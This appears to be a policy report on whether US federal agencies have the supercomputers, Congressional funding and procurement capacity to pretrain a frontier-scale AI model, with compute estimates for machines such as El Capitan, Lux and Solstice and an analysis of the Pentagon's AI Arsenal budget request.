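An agency would save a lot of money by using existing weights instead of training its own model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which would cost about $500,000 at Epoch's cost per chip for the Abilene site. An agency with many users would need many more chips, but it would also need them to run a model it had trained itself. Using existing weights avoids the cost of training, which is $49 million for the smallest frontier-scale run and perhaps ten times that including experiments. A licence for closed weights would offset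 some of the saving.

Having a copy of a model does more to protect the government from losing access to it than to show that the model can be trusted. Engineers can examine the weights and run as many tests as they like, but they still can't be sure what the developer put into the training data. A licence can also restrict use or expire, though the developer of an open model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

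The copy will also become outdated, but an agency could replace it every few months for as long as somebody released good new weights. If American developers stopped releasing them and refused to license their best closed models, officials would have to choose between using an older model, using a foreign one and training their own.

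## Whether government has enough computing power

The government already owns a computer that could, in theory, complete the smallest frontier-scale training run. El Capitan, the classified machine at Lawrence Livermore, could reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's total, in five to six weeks. NNSA would have to stop its nuclear weapons simulations for that long, and it has given no public sign that it wants to. The Energy Department's other machines are slower, shared among many users or unfinished.

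The government therefore has enough chips for a small run, but no team is known to have enough of them to itself for months.

### The machines

The Energy Department's El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora ranked second, third and fourth on the November 2026 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). A Chinese machine ranked first. The ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it tests the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need, and companies don't enter most of their AI clusters.

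The department's newest machine is Lux at Oak Ridge, which opened on 16 November. A larger one, Discovery, should follow in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Both come from a $1 billion deal with AMD.

| Machine | AI chips | Owner | Site | Delivery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | About 44,000 AMD MI300A | NNSA | Livermore | 2024 | Running, classified |
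| Frontier | AMD MI250X | Energy Department | Oak Ridge | 2022 | Running |
| Aurora | Intel Max | Energy Department | Argonne | 2023 | Running |
| Lux | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Energy Department, with AMD | Oak Ridge | 2026 | Open since November |
| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Not public | Argonne | First half of 2026, as announced | No opening announced |
| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia, probably Vera Rubin | Not settled | Argonne | No public date | Planned |
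| Doudna | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not public | Energy Department | Berkeley | 2026, as first announced | Still to come in June 2026 |
| Discovery | AMD, number not public | Energy Department | Oak Ridge | 2028 | Planned |
| Mission and Vision | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not public | NNSA's laboratory | Los Alamos | No firm date when announced | Planned |
| Blueback | 128 AMD MI300A | The Pentagon | A Navy centre in Mississippi | Announced in 2023 | In use |

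Equinox is probably late. Nvidia (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, and in May 2026 the company said it was "being stood up now". But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, lists both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". The best evidence is that Oak Ridge, in a November announcement, called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission, which would be hard to explain if Equinox were already running.

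Blueback, one of the larger machines that the Pentagon's shared computing program has announced, consists mostly of ordinary processors. The Pentagon has no publicly known AI cluster on the scale of Equinox, which is why it proposed the AI Arsenal. Classified machines could be larger.

Outside both departments, the National Science Foundation paid for the Horizon supercomputer at the University of Texas. It opened in November with 4,000 GPUs, according to FOX 7 Austin's *UT Austin launches Horizon, the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer* (2026).

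### Which chips will Solstice use?

In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced that Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century* reports that in May 2026 Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, described it as having 100,000 chips from the next generation, Vera Rubin, and put its speed at 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10^21 operations per second.

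Vera Rubin is the better guess, because Buck's figure suggests that the plan changed rather than that he used the wrong name. His figure works out to 50 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, exactly the speed TechSpot gives for a Rubin chip using 4-bit numbers. The October figure of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together works out to 20 × 10^15 per chip, which fits Blackwell.

A change of chips makes sense because nobody has yet paid for the machine. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might help build and finance a centre with 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the main supplier. It expected the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. Smith doesn't name Solstice, but this is almost certainly the same machine because the site, supplier and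 number of chips match.

Argonne and Nvidia have not published a delivery date for Solstice. The October 2025 announcement gave a date only for Equinox. A year later, Nvidia was still "developing" the Energy Department's largest supercomputer for research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Commits $1B To US Science*.

### Why "exaflops" overstate training speed

Computers can store a number in 64 bits, 16 bits or as few as 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips can process them much faster, so companies tend to advertise the speed for shorter numbers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* concluded that the 2,200 exaflops almost certainly referred to calculations with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

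A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. That is often enough to run a finished model, but training changes each weight slightly at each step, and rounding to 4 bits would erase many of those changes. Most developers therefore train in a mixture of 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, with a few operations at higher precision. Nvidia's researchers have pretrained models largely in 4-bit numbers, so this part of the gap may shrink.

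The advertised speed of 20 × 10^15 operations per second per Blackwell chip probably includes a second doubling from "sparsity", which lets the chip skip weights that engineers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary pretraining doesn't use sparsity. Without it, the speed is 10 × 10^15, which halves to 5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and to 2.5 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers.

Lux offers a rough check on these figures because its AMD chips compete directly with Blackwell. Oak Ridge lists Lux's peak as 40 exaflops in 4-bit numbers, 20 in 8-bit and 0.317 in 64-bit, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Lux has about 4,030 chips, so each chip's peak is about 10 × 10^15 operations per second in 4-bit numbers and 5 × 10^15 in 8-bit, the same as for Blackwell.

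At 16-bit precision, the original Solstice and Equinox would peak at 275 exaflops. At 35% utilisation they would sustain about 96 exaflops, which is 4% of the advertised total.

The Top500 understates Lux's capacity to train AI models relative to Frontier's. Lux scored about a sixth as high as Frontier, but it could train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in about four months, compared with Lockwood's estimate of three to six months for Frontier.

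### How long would a run take?

These estimates use the usual formula and assume 16-bit arithmetic, 35% utilisation and every chip working on one job. The estimate for El Capitan starts from HotHardware's figure of about 2.7 exaflops for the machine's 64-bit peak. AMD rates its chips as 16 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (operations per second) | Days to reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
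|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 1.0 × 10^19 | 165 | 330 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Equinox | 2.5 × 10^19 | 66 | 132 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10^19 | 38 | 75 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Solstice, if built with Blackwell | 2.5 × 10^20 | 7 | 13 | 6.8 × 10^26 |

A laboratory's first attempt might well fall short of 35%, particularly on El Capitan, because engineers have developed training software mainly for Nvidia's chips. At 15%, El Capitan would still reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP in about three months.

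All these machines compare less favorably if private companies are further ahead than outsiders know. If a closed 2026 model used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, El Capitan would need more than seven months to reach a tenth of that, and Equinox would need more than a year. Only Solstice could do it within an ordinary training period, taking about 40 days.

Solstice would be considerably faster with Vera Rubin chips. TechSpot reports that a rack of 72 can perform 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second in 8-bit training, or about 17 × 10^15 per chip. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips could perform 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nine times Grok 4's total. That utilisation is optimistic, because Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply only 28% of the 8-bit peak. At 28%, the total would be 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

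But Solstice might still arrive too late. If the size of the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's, a run of 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP would fall below a tenth of the largest in spring 2028. Argonne was still gathering ideas in August 2026. If it chose investors early in 2027 and the first phase took 18 months, the machine would open in the second half of 2028. The timing would matter less if companies still kept their totals secret, since only known runs count under the definition.

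A private machine of the size first announced for Solstice already exists. The Abilene cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra has more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia.

### One run gets only part of a machine

The national laboratories built their largest computers to be shared by many research projects. About 60% of the computing time on Frontier and Aurora goes to winners of INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers around the world. The Department of Energy awards another 20% to 30% for its own priorities, and laboratory directors allocate the rest.

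If officials left INCITE's share alone, they would have about 40% of the computing time, equivalent to 146 days a year of the whole machine. On Frontier, that would be enough for the smallest frontier-scale run only if it went as fast as the fast end of Lockwood's estimate, and every other project in that 40% would have to stop.

AMD, the industrial partner on Lux, paid part of the cost and gets about half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (each node has eight chips). The Genesis Mission gets the other half, about 14 million chip-hours. At 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

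So even a full year of the government's share of Lux would provide slightly less computing power than the smallest frontier-scale run needs, unless engineers used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. The run would also displace all the Genesis projects. AMD lists projects to design fusion plants, develop materials and forecast river conditions in the Tennessee Valley. The materials project includes building foundation models, but for jobs such as designing the structure of 3D-printed alloys.

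No industrial partner has a claim on half of El Capitan's time, but the machine is on a classified network. A team without clearances would have to use Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified sister machine, which is about a tenth of the size and would need about a year for the same run. NNSA also buys its machines mainly for simulation. When Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked companies about technology for 2029 and 2030, it did so to serve NNSA's weapons simulation programme.

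In his notes on Equinox, Lockwood guesses that the machine will be an Oracle "dedicated region", meaning cloud equipment that Oracle would install in Argonne's building. If so, Oracle might run the machine, and the contract would determine whether Argonne could give all 10,000 chips to one team.

### Who may use Solstice?

Argonne has not settled who may use Solstice or on what terms. The original announcement, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, promised "shared computing power between government and industry" but gave no proportions. In it, Argonne also said researchers would use Solstice and Equinox to "develop and train new frontier models" for open science. This is the most direct official statement that someone should train large models on a government site. Argonne expected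 thousands of researchers to use the systems.

In July 2026 Argonne was still asking for advice on governance, user access and how to divide computing time, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). The lab invited organisations to use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve capacity. One idea is a consortium of universities and medical centres that would buy more computing together than any could alone.

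The universities are worried about the price. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents 112 research computing organisations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable tier for researchers and students, including those at smaller institutions. It also wants regional groups to be able to reserve time collectively (CASC, 2026). Private investors will want income from their $6 billion, so the laboratory could have to balance the demands of paying customers against those of academics who can't pay much. Both groups would object if one team wanted the entire machine for three months.

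The team might not need the entire machine, though. A 90-day run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 7% of Solstice with Blackwell chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 15%. The shares would be smaller with Vera Rubin chips. The department needs the contract to let it reserve several thousand connected chips without interruption, which would be more useful than a larger number of scattered hours.

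### Renting instead

An agency could also rent computing power. The model would still count as government-trained if the agency's own staff did the pretraining on chips reserved for them.

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for federal customers, with construction starting in 2026. The plan would add about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud facilities. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work.

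Based on Epoch's estimate of computing per unit of power at Abilene, Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts could support the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, or perhaps 1.2 million if that power also has to run the cooling. No single run could use them all, because the classified networks have to stay separate from each other and from GovCloud. Amazon hasn't published how the capacity is split, but an equal split would give each network the equivalent of 400,000 to 500,000 H100s, compared with 250,000 for Solstice with Blackwell chips.

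That would be enough for one large run if Amazon put most of a network's chips at a single site or joined its sites with very fast connections. Amazon might do neither, since many agencies will want to run finished models, and smaller buildings in several places suit that work better. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is much easier because it needs only the equivalent of 18,000 H100s for 90 days, less than 5% of one network under an equal split.

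Amazon might fill much of the space with its own Trainium chips, and a team used to Nvidia's would have to adapt its software. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so the largest blocks of capacity probably won't be ready before 2028. Still, renting looks like the quickest way for an agency without a supercomputer to attempt a training run, and it is the most plausible option for an intelligence agency.

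The Energy Department already has some rented or donated capacity. In October 2025, Oracle promised to give it immediate access to Nvidia chips, although the announcement didn't include the number of chips. In July 2026, Microsoft offered Genesis researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The $40 million wouldn't cover the smallest frontier-scale training run, even if one team got all of it.

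### The public share of AI computing

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's known AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) grouped the machines in their dataset by owner and added up the performance of each group. They counted a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. They classed machines as mixed if they had owners from both sectors or were private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from government.

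The public share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The real shift may have been larger, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

The figures cover the whole world and include universities, so the US government's share must be smaller than 15%. They also measure ownership, not access, and a government can rent computing power from a cloud company. Solstice will count as private if investors pay for nearly all of it and own the chips, even though it stands on a laboratory's campus.

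No newer figure for the public share has appeared, but the largest machines give some idea of the trend. El Capitan has about the same 16-bit speed as 44,000 H100s. That was 22% of the capacity of a 200,000-chip cluster like xAI's first Colossus in early 2025, but it is about 3% of Colossus 2's. If Solstice were running today with Blackwell chips, it would have a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity.

### What would settle the question

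The clearest evidence that the government has enough computing power would be a single large award of computer time. The smallest frontier-scale run needs about 16 million chip-hours on Equinox, more than the Genesis Mission's entire yearly share of Lux. If Argonne opened Equinox and gave one team that much time in a continuous block, it would show that the laboratories have both a big enough machine and the willingness to use it for a frontier run. If Equinox's time were divided among dozens of projects instead, the machine would be big enough for a frontier run but unavailable for one.

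For larger runs, the Solstice contract matters most. It should show who owns the chips, how much of the machine the department controls and whether it can reserve a large block for months. If the contract left those decisions to the investors, the department would have the same standing as any other customer, even though the machine is on its land.

For the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the equivalent would be reserving 20,000 or more H100-class chips at one site for a single job. The agency might well keep the reservation secret.

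## Whether Congress will pay

As of 4 December 2026, there was no public record of Congress approving any of the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for AI computing. Both chambers had refused the Energy Department a $1.2 billion budget for its AI and quantum office.

A first training run might not need either sum. The smallest frontier-scale run would cost about $49 million, or perhaps ten times that with experiments, and both departments spend far more than that every week. But Congress controls what they may spend money on, and it has not approved a programme to pretrain a large model.

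### From a request to a contract

The President's budget request is only a proposal. It covers a fiscal year, which starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began two months ago. Congress normally responds with two kinds of law. An authorisation sets a programme's policy and the amount Congress may provide for it, but only an appropriation provides the money. The Pentagon's appropriation is in one bill and the Energy Department's is in another, which also covers NNSA's nuclear weapons work.

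Annual appropriations usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so the majority party needs some votes from the minority. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority if it meets certain conditions, as Janes explains. Budget officials call money from the annual bills "discretionary" and money from reconciliation "mandatory". "Mandatory" is misleading here, because nothing obliges Congress to provide the money.

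When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. Such laws generally bar agencies from starting programmes that had no money the year before. Otherwise an agency could sign contracts in November for something Congress rejected in December. Congress can write in exceptions, but an agency has to persuade it to.

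An agency must also spend each appropriation on the purpose Congress gave it. To build a data centre and train a model there, the Pentagon would normally use construction money for the building, procurement money for the chips and research money to develop the model. Electricity, rent and routine services would come from operation and maintenance, the account that also covers fuel and exercises. If Congress funded the chips but delayed the building, the Pentagon could have to store the chips until the building was ready.

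Committees add instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. The joint statement on last year's law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, directs the Pentagon to comply with the House and Senate reports unless the statement overrides them. A paragraph in a report could therefore push the Pentagon towards training a model, or discourage it from doing so, without changing its funding.

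### What the AI Arsenal would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the Pentagon's request for AI computing as $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". Officials call the largest part AI Arsenal, and others often use that name for the whole. The common breakdown is $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The Pentagon's own tables instead divide the money by account and by the office that would receive it.

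| Amount | Account | Recipient | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | Procurement | Office of the Secretary | Secure data centres, and the first GPUs and supercomputers to go in them |
| $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency | Part of the overall plan, with no separate description |
| $4.2 billion | Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency | Part of the overall plan, with no separate description |

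The $29.5 billion would pay for buildings as well as chips. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describes building hardened data centres at several sites, all approved for highly classified work, and buying an "initial fleet" of GPUs and supercomputers. It does not give the number of chips or sites. The item belongs to Emil Michael's research and engineering office.

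The $12.3 billion is probably for running costs and services, which operation and maintenance money normally covers. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which would receive it, runs the Pentagon's networks. Some of the money may pay for computing that companies own. The overview includes investment in "contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", although a Pentagon official described the AI Arsenal to DefenseScoop as "government-owned AI infrastructure".

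Using procurement money for buildings is unusual. The reconciliation request contains only $407 million for defence-wide military construction, all of it for missile and homeland defence. Congress would probably have to state in the bill that the Pentagon may use the $29.5 billion for construction.

At the cost per chip that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site, $29.5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 945,000 H100s and the buildings to house them. That is nearly four times the computing power of the planned Solstice system with Blackwell chips. The actual number of chips would be lower, because secure buildings cost more and the Pentagon wants several of them. If the chips were spread over distant sites, no single training run could use them all.

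One phrase in the overview suggests that some of the money is for training AI models. The overview says the money would expand regional computing centres "to support a strategic training core". "Training" here probably refers to models rather than soldiers, because the passage is about computing and, a month later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that national centres would train very large models. However, the description of the $29.5 billion doesn't mention training, only AI computing needs from "strategic to tactical".

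All $46 billion in the request is for procurement or for operation and maintenance. None is for research, the account that would normally pay for developing a new model, so the request as written would fund a place to train a model but not a team to train it. The Pentagon could still use operating money for some of that work, or find research money elsewhere.

Two smaller items in the same overview do come from research accounts. One is $500 million for the priority projects in Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memo, which include automated intelligence reports and equipment maintenance. The Pentagon lists models among the things these projects should help it build, but doesn't mention pretraining. The other is $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified. That would cover about five of the smallest frontier-scale training runs, including the experiments for each,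 but the money could just as easily be for something unrelated, such as software for coordinating weapons.

The Pentagon requested all $46 billion for fiscal 2027, but reconciliation money can remain available for several years. Congress gave the Pentagon until September 2029 to commit most of what it received in the 2025 reconciliation law. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, calls the $46 billion a "multi-year" investment.

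The Pentagon's published plans show no sign of further funding on the scale of the $29.5 billion. The equipment budget that includes that sum covers all the office's purchases, and it falls to $190 million in fiscal 2028 and stays below $440 million a year through 2031. Private developers replace or add chips every year. Without new money, the Pentagon would not get a second fleet of chips, and its first would soon be too old for a training run near the frontier.

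### The AI Arsenal in Congress

All $46 billion depends on reconciliation. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the $4.2 billion item had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and has no discretionary money in the new request. The same is true of the $29.5 billion. The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion through the annual bills and another $350 billion through reconciliation, which is less certain. Its largest AI purchase is entirely in the reconciliation request.

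Congress has used reconciliation to fund the Pentagon before, supplying $113.3 billion of its $961.6 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025). This time the Pentagon wants three times as much through reconciliation. By July 2026 the top Republican appropriators had "poured cold water" on another such bill, according to Adam Lackey's *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026). Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and was arguing for money that could benefit his company. But his account of the appropriators fits what senators have written.

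The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the administration for moving core defence programmes into one-time spending. The committee argues that companies won't expand their factories unless they can expect orders every year. It adds that a continuing resolution does not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. It also complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. These objections mostly concern missiles, but they apply just as well to data centres that will need new chips every few years.

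Congress could put the AI Arsenal in the annual bill instead, but it would have to cut other spending or raise the bill's total. The Senate committee recommended $1.0727 trillion, $25 million less than the administration requested for the same activities. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) has almost the same total. Within its total, the Senate committee added $92 billion to the request for its own priorities. Those it listed include munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding, but not AI computing.

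Adding the AI Arsenal would make the defence bill harder to pass. Representative Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defence spending panel, already objects to a trillion-dollar defence bill while other spending falls, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). Democrats could block an annual bill in the Senate but not a reconciliation bill, which is one reason to use reconciliation.

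The defence authorisation bills would not solve this problem, because the Pentagon would still need an appropriation even if one of them endorsed the AI Arsenal by name. The Senate version authorises about $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon, $239 million more than the discretionary request, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that Congress had not passed a final version by early September.

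In June, the administration also sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, mostly to pay for the war with Iran and replace munitions. Lackey found no dedicated money in it for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details.

Public records up to 4 December don't show Congress passing a reconciliation bill with the $350 billion. The continuing resolution in force until midnight on 11 December gives the AI Arsenal nothing, because the programme had no money last year and was not part of the annual request. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the new Congress will have to start again.

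The Pentagon could try to move money from other programmes. Congress lets it transfer several billion dollars a year between accounts, subject to conditions and usually with the committees' approval. That could pay for a modest cluster, but appropriators who dislike the AI Arsenal's funding would have to agree to the transfer.

### How much of the Genesis money is new?

In July, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. About 15 agencies have made these commitments, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the agencies must be counting appropriations they already have, money they hope to receive, or both. There is no public breakdown of how much is new.

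The Energy Department's AI research funding is much smaller. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that in March the department offered $293 million for teams working on the mission's scientific challenges. That is about 6% of the $5 billion. Most of the first awards came from this programme.

For fiscal 2027 the administration wanted $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers refused to create a separate budget for it. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, FedScoop reported. The two figures don't cover exactly the same work, so the 61% difference is not simply a cut. The department could spend less than the ceiling, but it couldn't use money from those offices to exceed it.

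Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding" and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress". In April he had praised lawmakers' "fantastic support" but was already warning that the government was short of AI supercomputers. The Senate ceiling would not fix that shortage, because the first phase of Argonne's planned 100,000-GPU centre alone needs at least $6 billion, almost 13 times as much. This helps explain why the laboratory is looking for private investors.

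Zhang wrote in November that Gil had disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The accusation is hard to check because an agency can change what it funds without formally transferring money. If an office's total budget stays the same and it starts spending $250 million on AI projects, some other work will get less. Gil and his critics could therefore both be describing the same budget accurately.

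In January, the government told Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, that it was ending a grant programme through which he had hoped to renew his funding. He then won money from Genesis for AI that designs genomes (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). He was lucky that his laboratory already used AI. His case shows how a scientist's funding can shift towards AI, but not that Genesis received the money from the programme that ended.

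The administration also wants to cut the National Science Foundation from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that Genesis was worth funding but couldn't replace the foundation's work. This dispute is more about the administration's priorities than about diverting money, since the foundation is a separate agency with its own appropriation. But it could still hurt the laboratories' chances of training a large model. If researchers blame Genesis for losing their grants, their representatives in Congress will be less willing to give one AI project a large share of the remaining money.

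### Compared with the technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about $2 billion a day, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025.

| Federal sum | Amount | Time for the four companies to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal and related computing, requested | $46 billion | 23 days |
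| Genesis commitments across all agencies | More than $5 billion | About 2.5 days |
| Energy Department AI and quantum office, requested | $1.2 billion | About 14 hours |
| Senate ceiling for Genesis work | $467.8 million | Under 6 hours |

The comparison exaggerates the gap between government and the companies, because their $725 billion in capital spending covers much more than training runs. It includes Amazon's warehouses and the servers that run email, and most of the companies' new AI chips will serve customers or be split among many projects.

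The $46 billion requested for the AI Arsenal is far more than the government would need to complete one frontier-scale run, though far less than it would need to match the whole industry. The 18,000 H100-class chips for the smallest such run would cost about $560 million, or 1.2% of the request. If Congress cut the request by nine-tenths, the remainder would still be several times the cost of those chips.

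The larger problem is that the companies spend this much every year. An agency could reach the frontier with a single appropriation, but it would need a growing annual budget to stay near it. Neither department's published request includes one.

### Which agency would gain?

If Congress passes a reconciliation bill that includes the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon would eventually have more computing power than any other agency, even if lawmakers cut the amount heavily. If officials committed the money as slowly as they did after the 2025 law, they would still be signing contracts in 2028, and large sites take about two years to build. To train a model itself, the Pentagon would also need research money or a team from elsewhere. Otherwise, companies would probably do the training in its new buildings.

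**If Congress passes only the annual bills,** the Energy Department's science laboratories would have the advantage because they could train a model without a large new computing budget, which the Pentagon needs to build the AI Arsenal. The Genesis appropriation would not cover even the smallest run, which would cost about $490 million with its experiments, slightly more than the Senate's ceiling for all Genesis work. The laboratories would therefore have to use machines they already own or a reserved share of a centre that investors had paid for.

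**A continuing resolution for the whole year** would favour existing machines even more. This is a real possibility, since the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under one. NNSA already has El Capitan and a large budget for weapons computing. The Senate authorisation bill allows $41 billion for the Energy Department's defence work, most of it NNSA's, and the computing for the smallest run would cost about 0.1% of that. NNSA could probably describe a model for weapons research as part of its existing simulation programme rather than a new one. A general-purpose model would be much harder to justify that way.

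Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon would mostly keep buying commercial AI, because it already has contracts and accounts for that. Even this could be difficult. Lackey reports that the war with Iran drained the operation and maintenance accounts, which pay for most of the military's AI software. A commander might have to choose between a software licence and a training exercise. Tight budgets would make an in-house model even less likely, since an agency would have to pay for it years before anyone could use it.

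**An emergency appropriation** would suit a national project. Congress can pass one whenever it agrees that a crisis is serious enough. A single law can combine construction, procurement and research money and give it to any agency Congress chooses. The June request shows the administration is willing to use this route for a war, but it has not proposed an emergency bill to train a model.

The intelligence agencies are the hardest to assess, because Congress could already have paid for a cluster in a classified part of the defence bill. An agency funded this way would avoid the public argument over the AI Arsenal, but it would still have to convince the few members of Congress who review those budgets. They might approve a $500 million cluster with little resistance, but a $30 billion one would be hard to fit into a classified budget without displacing satellites or other large programmes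 they have supported for years.

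## Whether agencies can buy, site and staff a training programme

An agency that has the money still needs chips, a building with enough power and engineers who can keep a long training run going. The fastest way to get chips is to rent them or let a company install its own, but then the company has a say in who uses them. The national laboratories employ most of the government's suitable staff, but they have little experience with large language models. The largest one they are publicly known to have pretrained used less than 1% of the computing needed for the smallest frontier-scale run.

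### How long a purchase takes

Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre chips every one to two years. An agency that takes much longer than that to buy chips will install ones that the leading developers are already replacing.

| Route | Case | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory purchase | Aurora | Request for proposals, January 2014 | Open to researchers, January 2025 | 11 years |
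| Partnership | Lux | Announcement, October 2025 | Open to researchers, November 2026 | 13 months |
| Partnership | Solstice | Announcement, October 2025 | Second half of 2028, if investors sign early in 2027 | About 3 years |
| Other transaction agreement | The Pentagon and OpenAI | Signature, June 2025 | Planned end of the prototype, July 2026 | 13 months |
| Cloud contract | The Pentagon's shared cloud contract | First plan, September 2017 | Contracts with four companies, December 2022 | 5 years, then much less for each order |

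The times for Lux and Solstice flatter the partnerships slightly, because the department must have negotiated for a while before it announced anything.

A laboratory normally buys a supercomputer in stages. It documents the scientific need, asks manufacturers for proposals and chooses a manufacturer, often before the chips exist. The manufacturer delivers a small test system and later the full machine. The laboratory accepts the machine only after it has run an agreed set of programs at the promised speed and stayed in operation for an agreed time.

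Berkeley's Doudna supercomputer is partway through this process. In January 2026, Berkeley Lab received a test system with 144 Nvidia Blackwell chips so that staff and the manufacturer, Dell, could practise the installation and prepare software for more than 11,000 users. The full machine will use the next generation of chips.

Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne, shows how badly a purchase can go. Three laboratories jointly requested proposals in January 2014, and the following year the Energy Department announced a $200 million contract with Intel and Cray for a machine due in 2018. Intel then cancelled the processor the design relied on. The department changed the plan to a machine more than five times as fast, due in 2021, but Intel had trouble manufacturing the new chips. Intel finished installing the hardware in June 2023, and researchers got general access in January 2025. In the meantime,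 Nvidia had released five generations of data-centre chips.

Most supercomputer purchases go more smoothly. The Frontier supercomputer took about four years. Los Alamos expects to fully deploy its two new machines, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*), two and three years after their announcement. Oak Ridge's Discovery should arrive in 2028 and be ready for use in 2029.

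Some of the delay comes from the Department of Energy wanting an unusual machine. IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025) explains that Discovery will use a special variant of AMD's AI chips, with features that scientific simulations need. An agency that only wanted to train models could order the same systems companies buy and skip much of the design work. It would still have to run a competition, prepare a building and wait behind much larger customers.

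### The partnerships at Oak Ridge and Argonne

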